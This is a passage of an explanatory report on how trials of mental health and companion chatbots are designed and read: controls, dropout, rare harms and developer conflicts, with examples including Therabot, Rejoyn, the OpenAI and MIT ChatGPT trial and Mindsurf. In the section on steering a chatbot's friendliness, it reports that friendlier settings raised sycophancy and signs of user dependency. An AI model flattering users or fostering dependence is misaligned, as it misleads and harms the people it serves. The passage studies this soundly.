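Patients in the Therabot and Rejoyn trials both started at about 15 points on the PHQ-9, so the results can be roughly compared. Users of the two products improved by similar amounts, 7.9 points for Therabot and 6.9 for Rejoyn. But Therabot users improved by 3.7 points more than the waitlist, while Rejoyn users improved by 1.8 points more than the sham group. This shows how much smaller an app's advantage can look when the control group also has an app to use. We can't tell from these figures which product is better, because Rejoyn's patients were already taking antidepressants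 that hadn't helped enough and the trials differed in length.

This sham's shapes task took as long as Rejoyn's faces task, but sham sessions contained nothing else, while Rejoyn sessions also included a lesson and an activity (Hudgens, Purnajo and colleagues, 2026, *Supporting the Primary Outcomes of the Mirai Trial*). Rejoyn users therefore received more material and probably spent more time and attention on their sessions. The trial can't separate the effects of the faces task from those of the lessons. In Psychiatric News' *Rejoyn*, John Torous, a Boston psychiatrist who directs a digital psychiatry programme, asked what the active ingredient was, given that both groups had improved.

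Hudgens and colleagues, who include employees of Otsuka and its partner Click Therapeutics, tried to show that the benefit matters to patients. They estimated that a person needs to improve by 8 or 10 points on the MADRS to notice a meaningful change. Among Rejoyn users, 50% improved by at least 8 points and 45% by at least 10, compared with 45% and 35% of sham users. The margin of error for each comparison includes zero difference, and the team chose the thresholds after the trial, using the same data. Taken at face value, the figures mean that between 11 and 19 people would have to use Rejoyn instead of the sham for one more to improve noticeably.

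The same paper lists the sham as a limitation of the trial because the effect might have been larger against a waitlist. A sham is meant to reduce the measured effect, by excluding the benefit of simply using an app and speaking to attentive staff.

A sham group also makes harms easier to interpret. During the six weeks of treatment, six people in the Rejoyn group had clinically important suicidal thoughts or behaviour, as did nine in the sham group, which was almost the same size. Without that comparison, the six cases would be alarming. A waitlist could provide a similar comparison only if researchers monitored its members as closely as the app's users, but they often have much less contact with people on a waitlist.

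### Matching the comparison to the claim

The best comparison depends on the decision that someone will make with the result.

| Control group gets | Question the trial can answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing until the trial ends | Are people better off with access to the product? | ChatMind lowered depression by 2.7 points more than surveys alone (Kuta and colleagues) |
| An earlier version | Does the new ingredient change anything? | Generated text improved Woebot's summaries but not satisfaction (Campellone and colleagues) |
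| Another app or activity | Is the product a better use of the same time? | Replika and word games led to similar loneliness (Guingrich and Graziano) |
| A general chatbot | Is a specialised product worth choosing over one that people already have? | ChatMind and ChatGPT differed by 0.2 points, with a wide margin of error (Kuta and colleagues) |
| A sham | Does the supposed ingredient work beyond attention and hope? | Rejoyn's advantage was 1.8 points on a 60-point scale (FDA) |
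| A person | Can the product stand in for human contact? | Texting a student reduced loneliness and texting Sam did not (UBC) |

A company that promises its chatbot will deliver a particular therapy needs to compare it with something close to a sham, because the promise is about one ingredient of the product. Most companion chatbots come with a looser promise of companionship, and their users choose between the chatbot and a game, a free general chatbot or a message to someone they know. A sham version of these products would be hard to build and would answer a question few buyers have. Testing against one of the real alternatives is cheaper and more useful, provided the company names that alternative in its registry entry and wherever it advertises the result.

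## The OpenAI and MIT trial: measuring loneliness, dependence and harm

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran one of the few large chatbot trials designed to look for harm; most trials test whether the product helps. All the participants used ChatGPT for four weeks, while the researchers varied how it communicated and what people talked to it about. The most widely reported finding was that heavy users ended up lonelier and socialised less. But the researchers didn't randomly assign how much people used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show that heavy use was the cause.

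### Nine ways to spend a month with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports on 981 people who exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. Participants typed, spoke to a neutral voice with a professional, distant manner, or spoke to an engaging voice with more personality than the standard product. Within each mode, some participants got a daily personal prompt, such as reflecting on a treasured memory, some got a daily practical prompt, such as learning to budget, and some chose their own topics. This made nine groups of about 109 people each.

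OpenAI's companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), reports that participants had to use a special ChatGPT account for at least five minutes a day over 28 days, and could use it for longer if they liked. They received $100 for finishing. Questionnaires measured loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning signs of compulsive or unhealthy use.

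The researchers measured loneliness and socialising before participants started. They first measured dependence and problematic use at the end of week 1, since people can hardly report dependence on an account they haven't used. But any dependence that an engaging voice created in the first few days would be included in the starting score, and the analysis would subtract it.

At first, voice seemed better for users than text. In the early analysis that Phang and colleagues summarise, people who used either voice were less lonely, less dependent and had fewer signs of problematic use than people who typed, "when controlling for usage duration". That adjustment undermines the random assignment, because the mode can affect how long people talk. Suppose a pleasant voice leads contented people to chat for ten minutes a day, while only unhappy people type for that long. Comparing ten-minute users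 would then mean comparing contented speakers with unhappy typists, so voice would look beneficial even if it had no effect on these outcomes.

The revised paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effect of the assigned conditions on the outcomes. Each mode had about 327 people, enough to reliably detect differences of roughly 0.2 standard deviations, or somewhat smaller ones if people's first scores predict their last ones well. The trial therefore does not support the idea that a warmer voice makes people much lonelier, or much less lonely, within a month. It provides weaker evidence about particular combinations, such as an engaging voice with personal topics, because each had only about 109 people.

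Dropout is another reason for caution. Only 39% of the 2,539 people recruited completed the study. An analysis of finishers, unlike an intention-to-treat analysis, leaves out people who quit, and those who became distressed or bored by the chatbot may have been especially likely to quit.

OpenAI took part in this trial of its own product. Four of the paper's eleven authors worked at OpenAI and seven at MIT, whose researchers are listed first. OpenAI supplied the product and obtained ethical approval jointly with MIT. Its employees also led the companion paper, which used automated classifiers to look for emotional content in the trial's conversations. After a pilot with about 100 people, the partners preregistered their questions on AsPredicted and made the record public. They asked how mode and topic affected four outcomes. For each outcome, they compared two modes with the third and two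 topics with the third, which makes 16 tests in all. If the tests were independent and nothing had an effect, a 5% significance threshold would produce at least one false positive 56% of the time. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing an unflattering result about its heaviest users, though that result is the hardest to interpret.

### Why heavy users might be lonelier

Participants used ChatGPT for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than required, and even the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes. Phang and colleagues divided them into ten equal groups by total use. In the groups with the most use, socialising fell and dependence and problematic use rose, all by statistically significant amounts.

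Heavy use could have caused these changes by taking up time people would have spent with friends. People who were already becoming isolated could also have turned to ChatGPT more. Or something else could have caused both the changes and the heavy use. For example, a participant whose relationship ends in week two may feel lonelier, go out less and talk to the chatbot more. The correlation would be the same in all three cases. The product may also have influenced use, since the engaging voice with free choice of topic was the most common combination among the heaviest users. The researchers could test that properly by comparing average use between the assigned groups.

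News coverage was less careful. Fortune's headline was that ChatGPT "might be making frequent users more lonely". In response, Ophir, Tikochinski and colleagues (2025), from Ariel University, the University of Haifa and other institutions, wrote *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy*, a commentary on the first version of the paper. They argue that the data do not support claims of harm because the trial didn't assign how much people used the chatbot, the effects were small, and five minutes a day seems too little to make people lonely.

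Their main objection is right, but one of their arguments for it is wrong. They imagine a very lonely participant whose score improves from 32 to 22, still above average, and claim that the analysis would link his heavy use to his high final score. But Fang and colleagues adjusted for starting scores. After that adjustment, his final score would be lower than predicted, so his heavy use would be linked to less loneliness. The adjustment fails when something changes during the month, as in the example of the relationship that ends.

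Ophir and colleagues also suggest that the main lesson should be that participants were less lonely at the end, especially after using the engaging voice. This is no better supported than the claim of harm. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so participants might have become less lonely anyway, and the revised paper no longer finds an advantage for any mode. Participants also socialised less by the end, but the trial cannot show whether the chatbot caused that either. The commentary's warning is better supported: a lack of clear evidence of harm does not show that the product is safe.

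Surveys of existing users have the same weakness. In August 2026 *Nature Human Behaviour* published a study by Yutong Zhang and colleagues of 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a companion chatbot service. *Social Junk Food* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that people who used the service for companionship had lower self-reported wellbeing, and that the link was stronger among those who used it intensively or confided in it more. People with few friends were also more likely to seek companionship there. These results could arise because the product harms its users or because it attracts unhappy people.

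The study is more useful for what it shows about measurement. Only 12% of users gave companionship as their main reason for using the service, but about half described the chatbot as a friend, companion or partner. More than 80% of the chat sessions that some users donated centred on emotional or social support. That figure counts sessions, and only from people willing to share them, so it isn't directly comparable with the other two. Still, researchers running a trial will probably miss much of a chatbot's use for company if they ask participants only why they use it. 404 Media describes another observational study, from the laboratory that ran the student texting experiment. That study followed more than 2,000 people for a year and also linked chatbot use with loneliness.

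### Turning a chatbot's friendliness up and down

Randomly assigning people different amounts of companionable behaviour is a better way to find out whether it does harm. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, with 2,028 British adults chosen to match the census by age, sex and race. They work at the University of Oxford, the UK government's AI Security Institute, the company Mercor and the non-profit Meedan, none of which makes the model they tested, Meta's Llama 3.1.

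A language model turns text into long lists of numbers as it works out a reply. Kirk and colleagues identified the direction in which those numbers shift when the model behaves like a would-be friend, by joking, disclosing "feelings" or showing an interest in the user. They then added or subtracted a measured amount of that shift, called a steering vector, during each conversation. The five settings ran from −1 (cold and formal) through 0 (the ordinary model) to +1 (very eager for a relationship). In a separate study, 297 people found the model steadily friendlier at higher settings. Simulated users who asked the model to change its manner had little effect on a strongly steered model, but considerably changed models that had only written instructions.

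Participants talked to their assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomized whether participants discussed emotional topics or British politics, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. The table compares the two friendly settings with the two cold ones.

| Outcome | Friendly minus cold settings |
|---|---|
| Feeling understood by the AI (0–100) | +10.3 points |
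| Sadness that the week's conversations were over (0–100) | +6.0 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future (0–100) | +5.8 points |
| Seeing the AI as a friend more than a tool (0–100) | +14.5 points |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) |
| Social health | +0.04 standard deviations (−0.02 to 0.10) |

Friendlier chatbots made people more attached without making them measurably better or worse off. The intervals for health are narrow enough to rule out a difference as small as 0.2 in either direction, which the OpenAI and MIT trial could only just rule out. Discussing emotional matters for a month left people with slightly worse emotional health than discussing politics did (0.06 standard deviations, p = 0.033). Both comparisons are between groups that used a chatbot, so they don't show what would have happened without one.

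As the dose of friendliness increased, attachment and appeal peaked at +0.5 and then fell at +1, where the chatbot's friendliness apparently became off-putting. A company that tested only the ordinary model and the friendliest version could miss the setting that creates the most attachment. Products may be moving towards that setting. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models and found that friendliness rose each year, with the typical 2025 release matching a setting of about 0.28.

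Attachment alone is a poor measure of harm, because people are also sad to lose things that are good for them. Kirk and colleagues therefore borrowed the distinction between liking something and wanting it from addiction research. At the first session, people found the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap had narrowed to 4 points. Sadness at the end of each week's conversations, however, increased, mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose access.

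For each person, the team estimated whether liking and wanting rose or fell. In 23% of participants, wanting rose while liking fell, which the paper calls a signal of "dependency formation". This pattern was about four percentage points more common among people who got a friendly version than among those who got a cold one, or about one extra case for every 23 people given the friendly version. There was one extra case for every 11 people who discussed emotional topics with a friendly version, compared with people who discussed politics with a cold one.

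The classification depends only on the direction of each trend, so a slight fall in liking with a slight rise in wanting is enough. These figures therefore do not mean that one user in 23 becomes addicted. The p-value of 0.025 comes from a one-tailed test and would be about 0.05 with two tails. The steering also changed sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Scores on a standard sycophancy test rose from 37% at a setting of −1.5 to 89% at +1.5, so some of the attachment may have come from flattery.

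The trial compared chatbots with and without memory, which is similar to testing a feature against a sham version. Participants were not effectively blinded, because they noticed whether their chatbot remembered them. They rated its memory at 84 out of 100 with the feature and 33 without. Even so, memory made little difference to most outcomes.

Kirk and colleagues varied how friendly the AI was, but not how many minutes people spent talking to it. They ran a second trial in which 1,506 people talked to the AI only once, but they didn't randomly assign people between the two trials. Ophir and colleagues call for researchers to assign the amount of use directly. A company could do so by giving randomly chosen users a daily limit, or by sending reminders to only some users, provided everyone has agreed to take part. Another way is to take the chatbot away from people who already use it.

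### Counting the people who get worse

An average can stay flat while some people improve and others get worse. Drug trials deal with this by recording adverse events for each participant. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of adverse events in clinical trials* (Linardon, Fuller-Tyszkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) covered 171 app trials, of which only 55 reported adverse events. In the trials with usable figures, 6.7% of app users got worse.

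That percentage can't show whether apps do harm, because some users would have deteriorated anyway. Mood varies from week to week, and people fall ill, lose jobs and have arguments during any trial. If 67 out of 1,000 app users deteriorate, and 40 out of 1,000 similar people would have deteriorated without the app, the app harms at least 27 people. If 100 would have deteriorated without it, the app protects at least 33.

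*Effects of a Self-Guided Transdiagnostic Smartphone App on Patient Empowerment* reports a trial with more than 500 people in each group. After eight weeks, depression had worsened by a clinically important amount in 7.9% of the app group and 13% of the comparison group (p = 0.05). Without the comparison group, the 7.9% would look like harm from the app. The figures also depend on how worsening is defined, and rise to 27.6% and 44.4% if any increase in the depression score counts.

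A team can make deterioration look rare or common if it sets the threshold after seeing the data. *The Safety of Digital Mental Health Interventions*, a systematic review, therefore recommends setting the threshold in advance. It also found seven studies that reported no adverse events but described events that should have counted, such as new or worsening symptoms.

How a trial collects data on harm also matters. *Adverse Events of Mood Monitoring and Ambulatory Assessment* reviewed 77 studies in which people tracked their mood. Fifteen reported adverse events, and only three used a validated questionnaire to find them. The 15 relied on dropout counts, which miss anyone who got worse but stayed. Surveys miss the people who drop out. In the trial of the self-guided app, 40% of the app group and 59% of the comparison group had data at the follow-up assessment. The rates of worse depression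 were similar at that point (9% and 10%), but nobody knows how the missing participants were doing.

When a trial records every adverse event, most of them have nothing to do with the product. In *Unguided bibliotherapy and digital self-help interventions based on cognitive behavioural therapy*, a trial of self-help for socially anxious students, the most common adverse events were fevers and colds. A comparison group helps account for these, since colds should be about as common in both groups. But if the comparison group is on a waitlist, and being told to wait makes people worse, any app will look safer than it is.

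### A harm that strikes one user in 10,000

Suppose that a chatbot leads one user in 10,000 to a suicide attempt. In a trial with 300 people in the chatbot group, the chance that none of them is harmed this way is 0.9999³⁰⁰, or about 97%, so the trial has about a 3% chance of containing even one case.

| People in the chatbot group | Chance of at least one case |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 300 | 3% |
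| 981 (the whole OpenAI and MIT trial) | 9% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 95% |

Even one suicide attempt during the trial would prove little, because people who don't use chatbots also attempt suicide. If one person in 10,000 would attempt suicide during the trial anyway, and the chatbot doubled that rate, researchers would need about 235,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. No company will run a trial that large before launch, and drug companies don't either. They look for common harms in trials and for rare ones in reports from doctors and patients after the drug is on sale.

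For a popular chatbot, a rare harm can still affect many people. Phang and colleagues put ChatGPT's audience at more than 400 million people a week in early 2025. If 1% of them used it for company and one in 10,000 of those users came to harm, 400 people would be harmed. A trial in which none of 300 participants comes to serious harm shows only that the rate is probably below 1 in 100, which is not enough for a company to advertise its product as safe.

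The company's own records are the obvious place to look for rare harms. OpenAI ran its classifiers over more than three million ChatGPT conversations without employees reading them. Emotional use was concentrated in a small group of users, whom a trial with ordinary volunteers would mostly miss. But such records show only what people typed or said. As with the survey of Character.AI users, it is also hard to tell whether the chatbot caused any distress, because distressed people may seek it out.

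A company with millions of users could solve that problem by giving a new safety feature to a random half of them and counting crises in both halves. The difficulty is consent. Phang and colleagues say that users should know about, and opt in to, any experiment on their emotional wellbeing. Fewer people would then take part, and they would probably differ from the user base as a whole, but the company could still recruit far more of them than any university laboratory.

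### Harms to name before a companion trial begins

A trial of a few hundred people can detect the more common harms, some of which may precede the rare ones. The registry entry should list these common harms and give a threshold for each.

| Harm | How to count it | Suitable comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Worse depression or loneliness | Scores that rise past a threshold set in advance | Any group that answers the same surveys |
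| Suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Direct questions to everyone, plus the number of flagged conversations | Any group for the questions; another chatbot for the flags |
| Less contact with people | Number of people seen or spoken to each week | A group without the chatbot |
| Lost sleep or neglected work | Questions to everyone, plus the company's usage records | A group with another app |
| Dependence | Distress when access ends; wanting the chatbot more while liking it less | Another chatbot or version |
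| False beliefs that the chatbot encourages | Questions about specific beliefs; review of agreeable but wrong replies | A less agreeable version |

To measure dependence, a trial needs a comparison group that uses another chatbot, because questions about depending on a chatbot make no sense to people who don't have one. Companies also usually count frequent use as success. The makers of Flourish treated it as a sign of the app's appeal, but it could also be a sign of compulsion. Usage figures can't distinguish the two, so a trial needs to ask people how they feel about their use and what it displaces.

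False beliefs are on the list because Kirk and colleagues found that a month with a friendly chatbot made people more inclined to think that AI is really conscious, by 4.9 points out of 100. This finding shows that a chatbot's manner can change what people believe, although a belief about consciousness may do no harm.

Participants also need a way to report trouble during the trial. Kirk and colleagues put a "Report Harm" button in every conversation. Pressing it ended the session and alerted the researchers, and people used it only for technical faults. That is mildly reassuring about sudden distress, but users can report only what they recognise as harm, and someone slowly becoming dependent on a chatbot has little reason to press the button.

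## Mindsurf in Mexico: outside evaluators and the record of developer-run trials

OpenAI employees helped to run the ChatGPT trial, and the people who made Flourish, Therabot and Woebot co-authored the reports of their own trials. Mindsurf, a commercial wellbeing app with an AI chatbot, was evaluated by three outside economists at the University of Texas at Austin, who declare no conflicts of interest. *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care* (Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez, 2026) reports their six-month trial of the app with 1,964 Mexican women. Women with access to the app had better mental health than women without it, by about 0.3 standard deviations.

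### Six months with or without the app

Mindsurf's chatbot uses techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy and directs users to suitable exercises. The app also has a mood diary, guided audio and self-assessment questionnaires. The company restricts the chatbot to mental health topics, and a separate AI system checks for signs of acute distress.

The economists recruited women through Facebook and Instagram in April and May 2025. The advertisements mentioned a university study of emotional wellbeing but not an app, so they probably attracted fewer AI enthusiasts than one for an AI therapist would. Participants were 18 to 50 years old, had at least mild distress on a short questionnaire and came from households with monthly incomes below about $1,435. The economists randomly assigned 983 of them to premium access and 981 to a six-month waitlist. Six months is a long wait for someone in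 distress, but it allowed a much longer comparison than the Therabot trial's eight weeks. Response rates were 95% after one month and 82% after six, and were similar in both groups.

| Outcome, all three surveys combined | App group | Waitlist |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health index | 0.29 standard deviations better | – |
| At least moderate depression | 50% | 62% |
| At least moderate anxiety | 34% | 43% |
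| Loneliness index | 0.20 standard deviations better | – |
| Saw a therapist in the past month | about 20% | 15% |

The economists' own summary, *Can AI-Powered Mental Health Apps Improve Well-Being*, which Zijtregtop posted in September 2026, gives the reduction in moderate or worse depression as 12.6 percentage points.

The economists combined four questionnaires on depression, anxiety, stress and wellbeing into one index as their main outcome. The estimated effect on this index is almost 12 times its standard error, so no reasonable correction for multiple testing would make it insignificant.

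The 25 economists and mental health specialists who forecast the result gave a median prediction of 0.13 standard deviations after three weeks, less than the 0.31 measured after a month. But the measured effect is typical of app trials. *Public availability of evidence-based mental health apps* reports a pooled effect of 0.33 for publicly available apps. Angelucci and colleagues also compare their reduction of 1.6 points on a depression scale with a reduction of 1.5 points for Therabot, although the averages that Heinz and colleagues published imply a reduction of 3.7 points for Therabot.

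The economists had no stake in the product, but their waitlist control has the same limits as Therabot's. In particular, it can't show whether Mindsurf would reduce loneliness compared with another activity. Replika and Sam did not reduce loneliness in that kind of comparison.

Angelucci and colleagues found no evidence of harm. Severe depression was 2.7 percentage points less common in the app group, from a base of 10%, and severe anxiety was also less common. These results are reassuring, but the researchers do not report how many women deteriorated or how many conversations the company's system flagged. The depression questionnaire, the PHQ-8, also omits the question about suicidal thoughts found in the longer PHQ-9.

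### Why the benefit outlasted the use

The share of the app group that used Mindsurf fell from 82% in the first week to 36% in the eighth, 22% at three months and 10% at six. The benefit fell much less, from 0.31 standard deviations after one month to 0.25 after six.

At three months the economists randomized the app group a second time, so that half kept premium access for another three months and half kept only the mood diary. The women with longer access used the app for 68 more minutes in total, or 39% more, but their mental health was no better. The difference was −0.03 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.16 to 0.10.

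This result suggests that a health service could stop paying for premium access after three months. It is weaker evidence on whether use matters in general, because 68 minutes over three months is only about five minutes a week. The economists did not randomly vary how much women used the app in the first few weeks, when most use took place.

Angelucci and colleagues think that women learned useful habits early and no longer needed the app. Even after six months, the app group reported doing more breathing exercises, writing more about their feelings and keeping a sleep routine more often, which supports this explanation. The economists estimate that better sleep and healthier behaviour account for 34% to 48% of the effect on mental health. That estimate depends on strong assumptions, since people who feel better also tend to sleep better.

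The economists estimate that women who used Mindsurf for 151 minutes in the first month gained only 0.01 standard deviations more than women who used it for 20 minutes. This could also be because part of the benefit came from being in the favoured group, or from disappointment on the waitlist, since either would show up as a benefit even among women who barely opened the app.

The economists tested whether women were trying to please them. In the final survey, a random fifth of respondents were told that the economists expected the app to improve wellbeing, and then everyone answered some of the questions again. Women in the app group who heard this did not report less distress. However, the margin of error includes a reduction of about 0.50 points on the 12-point distress scale, nearly the app's whole effect of 0.55. More convincingly, women who scored high on a test of wanting to make a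 good impression did not show larger benefits.

The women reported most of the outcomes themselves. The exceptions were two timed tasks, counting zeros in a grid and naming the colours of words. The app group did slightly better on these after one month but not after two or six, and the combined difference was not significant. An app could well improve mood without making people faster at such tasks, so this is only weak evidence against a real benefit.

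The economists are now studying the effect of delay in *Windows of Opportunity* (Angelucci, Fabregas and Vazquez, 2026), a registered trial in which 600 women will get a wellbeing app almost immediately, after about a month, or once the trial is over. They suspect that people who seek help are briefly more motivated than usual, and that an app helps them less if it arrives later. All three groups will eventually get the app, so the trial can't compare waiting for help with being promised none.

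### What is known about the arrangement with the company

Angelucci, Fabregas and Vazquez registered the trial in the American Economic Association's RCT Registry on 24 April 2025, the day they list as the start of the intervention. The entry, *Digital Mental Health Care* (2025), lists the four questionnaires as primary outcomes. The economists originally planned for 4,000 women and surveys after three and six weeks. According to the entry's change log, on 2 November they reduced the number of women to about 2,000 and added the six-month survey.

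By then they had finished the one-month and two-month surveys, so they could have known that the app looked promising. The late change matters little, because the four outcomes stayed the same and the effects at one and two months were already large. A second registration, summarised on ClinicalTrials.Veeva as *Evaluating the Impacts of a Well-Being Mobile App in Mexico*, lists the University of Texas System as the organisation in charge.

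Outsiders must request access to the analysis plan, and the data are not public. But unlike the Study 329 article, the paper includes a table of every departure from the plan, with reasons. For example, the economists had planned to estimate the effect on women who used the app for at least 20 minutes a week, but switched to the effect on women who downloaded it.

The Agency Fund, a philanthropic organisation, provided the money. In the September summary, the economists write that they "partnered with a Mexican company", Mindsurf's maker, but they don't describe the contract or say who paid for the premium subscriptions, who held the data, or whether the company could have delayed or stopped publication. The registry's section on sponsors and partners is closed to the public.

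The economists ran the surveys, so the company probably never controlled the answers on which the main result depends. The usage records must have come from the company's systems, and the economists never saw the conversations. The company could therefore have distorted the usage figures, but would have found it hard to distort the depression figures. It might still have had the power to suppress the paper, and a sentence in the paper about publication rights would have settled whether it did.

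Outside evaluators can also ask questions that a company has little reason to ask. A business that sells monthly subscriptions gains nothing from showing that customers can stop after three months. Angelucci and colleagues point out that if most of the benefit comes in the first few weeks, such a business may earn only a fraction of what its app is worth to users. Mindsurf sells mainly to institutions, at about $1 per user per month, which may make the finding less awkward for the company.

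Academics also benefit from striking results, even without a financial stake in the product. Angelucci and colleagues write that access can return up to 400 times its cost. Nearly all of that return comes from valuing a year of healthy life at $100,000 and applying that value to the reduction in depression. The return is about six times the cost if only the reduction in missed workdays is counted.

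### A confidence interval that is too narrow

Most trials of digital health products involve the developer. *Clinical Trials for Digital Health Interventions*, an umbrella review (a review of other reviews), covers 229 randomised trials of apps and other digital tools for nutrition, maternal health, mental health and sleep. The developer was directly involved in 73% of them, and the rest were independent.

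Developer-involved trials were more often preregistered than independent ones (odds ratio 2.47, p = 0.004), so preregistration doesn't indicate that a trial was independent. If 30% of independent trials were preregistered, for example, that ratio would mean about 51% of developer-involved trials were too. Companies may preregister more often because they expect more suspicion, or because their staff know the rules for medical products.

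The review also found that developer-involved trials had higher odds of a statistically significant result (odds ratio 1.23, 95% confidence interval 1.16 to 1.31). If half of the independent trials were significant, about 55% of the developer-involved trials would be. The difference is small but, given the confidence interval, looks almost certain.

That certainty comes from weighting the trials by sample size. A trial with 1,000 participants provides one data point on whether developer involvement goes with a significant result, as does a trial with 50. Counting the larger trial as 1,000 data points makes the confidence interval too narrow.

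The review's abstract gives no unweighted odds ratio, but the number of trials limits how precise one could be. The standard error of the logarithm of an odds ratio is smallest when half the trials in each group are significant:

- Smallest possible standard error = √(4/167 + 4/62) ≈ 0.30
- Standard error implied by the published interval ≈ 0.03

The published interval is therefore about ten times too narrow for 229 trials. An interval of that width would require more than 20,000 trials. If the unweighted odds ratio were also 1.23, its 95% interval would run from about 0.69 to 2.20 at its narrowest, which is compatible with no difference or a difference in the other direction. The unweighted ratio could be higher or lower than 1.23, because weighting gives a few large trials most of the influence.

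The review is therefore good evidence that developers are involved in most trials, but very weak evidence that their involvement changes the results. The case for a developer effect depends more on research in related fields. Industry sponsorship is associated with more favourable results in drug trials, and psychotherapy researchers have found a similar pattern, which they call researcher allegiance. *Effects of emotionally oriented parental interventions*, a review of parenting programmes, reports that several studies have found larger effects when the developer is on the research team. One large study of psychotherapy trials found the strongest effect when the developer was an author and also trained or supervised the therapists.

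Some of that allegiance effect may be real, since a therapist trained by the inventor may deliver the therapy with more skill or enthusiasm. This explanation mostly doesn't apply to an app, which delivers the same exercises whoever runs the trial. The remaining explanations are the developer's influence on the design, the analysis and the decision to publish, and any extra help company staff give participants.

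### Fourteen trials of Headspace and one of Calm

The meditation apps Headspace and Calm together had an estimated 90% or so of the active users of mental health apps in 2019. O'Daffer (2022), in *Efficacy and Conflicts of Interest in Randomized Controlled Trials*, searched for all randomised trials of either app published up to May 2021 and found 14 of Headspace and one of Calm.

| Company involvement and preregistration | Headspace trials, out of 14 |
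|---|---|
| Conflict statement mentions the company | 7 |
| Authors state that they have no conflict | 4 |
| No conflict statement | 3 |
| Company staff analysed data and were coauthors | 2 |
| Company gave free premium access | 10 |
| Preregistered | 5 |

The company rarely controlled the trials directly. Its staff helped analyze only two of the 14 trials, and 13 had no company funding (the other was unclear). The most common link was free subscriptions, which ten trials received. Only seven trials mentioned the company in a conflict statement, so at least three research teams accepted free access without listing it as a conflict.

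Free access probably has little influence on any one analysis, but it affects which apps researchers choose to study. O'Daffer attributes the gap between 14 trials and one to Headspace's willingness to supply its product. A consumer may conclude from the larger number of trials that Headspace is the better app, when researchers may have chosen it because it was cheaper to test.

The results were mixed. Depression improved in three of the four trials that measured it, wellbeing in four of eight and stress in two of five. Nine of the 14 trials had fewer than 102 participants, too few to reliably detect even a medium effect. One trial compared Headspace with sham meditations delivered through the same app and found no difference in students' mindfulness or critical thinking. O'Daffer recommends that researchers who accept a free app compare it with another app or activity instead of a waitlist.

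The Calm trial had no reported company involvement, but it was still not a strong trial because it was not preregistered, included only 88 students and used a waitlist control group.

### Disclosure and the stronger measures

Disclosure informs readers but does not change a trial's design or analysis. Disclosure statements can also be hard to interpret. *Digital mental health tools for use by individuals in opioid use recovery* describes four studies of reSET-O, a smartphone app from Pear Therapeutics. Pear or a partner company funded all four studies, and all four reported positive outcomes. In two of them, the authors stated that they had no relevant financial interests but also listed financial partnerships.

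Even an honest disclosure statement covers only one paper. Readers of a Headspace trial could learn from it that the company had supplied the subscriptions, but not how free access had skewed the wider research towards one app. Disclosure statements also do not reveal trials that a company never published.

Other measures take some decisions away from the company.

| Measure | What the company gives up | US drug trials | App trials |
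|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Nothing | Law towards the FDA; journal custom in articles | Common, with gaps |
| Outside analysts | Control of the analysis | No requirement, but FDA statisticians can rerun it before approval | Mindsurf; some studies of opioid recovery apps |
| Data held by a third party | Early sight of results and the chance to alter records | No general requirement | Probably Mindsurf's surveys, but not its usage records |
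| Contractual right to publish | The power to bury a bad result | No requirement, but the registry must state whether a contract restricts the investigator | Unknown for Mindsurf |
| Pooled or outside funding | The choice of researchers | No requirement | Philanthropic grant for Mindsurf; public grants for some opioid recovery apps |

An outside analyst matters more for wellbeing apps than for drugs because most of these apps never go before the FDA. Journals could require one, as the medical journal *JAMA* did from 2005 to 2013 for industry-sponsored trials that only company statisticians had analysed.

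Pooled funding gives companies the least control over trials, because they pay into a common fund and someone else decides which products to test and who will test them. Italy has funded independent drug research this way since 2005, through a 5% levy on drug companies' promotional spending. App makers have no comparable fund, and small companies would probably resist paying for trials of their competitors' products.

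A contractual right to publish keeps a company from suppressing a disappointing trial. It is the easiest of these measures to adopt, because it takes one clause in the contract with a university team and disadvantages the company only if the result is bad. The team can quote the clause in its registry entry before the first participant enrols. The right is worth less if the company holds the only copy of the data, so the team should also have its own copy.

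### The case for developers

Developers have good reasons to take part in trials of their own products. They know how the software works, can fix it when it fails and can supply exact usage records, which the Flourish trial lacked. They can also pass a message about suicide to someone who can help. According to the review of parenting programmes, a developer's presence also helps to ensure that participants receive the programme as intended.

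Developers also pay for trials when others won't. Excluding developers would leave about a quarter of the trials in the umbrella review, and O'Daffer credits Headspace's support with producing evidence that would otherwise not exist. Calm's record shows what can happen without such support. Mindsurf found evaluators who had a grant, but most small companies can't count on finding them, and a funder may not want to pay for a trial of a product that could disappear within a year.

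Independent evaluators don't always run demanding tests, either. Otsuka tested Rejoyn against a sham and narrowly missed its primary outcome. The economists in Mexico tested Mindsurf against a waitlist and found a clear benefit. Otsuka's trial gives better evidence about whether the product's active ingredient works, although the company had far more to gain from a good result.

Finally, a developer's trial may succeed because the product is good. Companies have reason to test their most promising products and drop the rest, while independent researchers may pick an app because it is popular or free. Developers may also run larger trials, which detect real effects more often. The umbrella review can't separate these explanations from bias, because it compares different products in different trials.

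Separating them would take a comparison like Oostrom's for drugs, with two trials of the same version of the same app and the same control group, one run by the company and one by outsiders. Linardon and colleagues found that replications of any kind are rare among app trials. A company that believes in its result could therefore go beyond disclosing its interest and offer an outside team free access to the app, the original protocol and an unconditional right to publish.

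## Two weeks without AI: testing a product people already use

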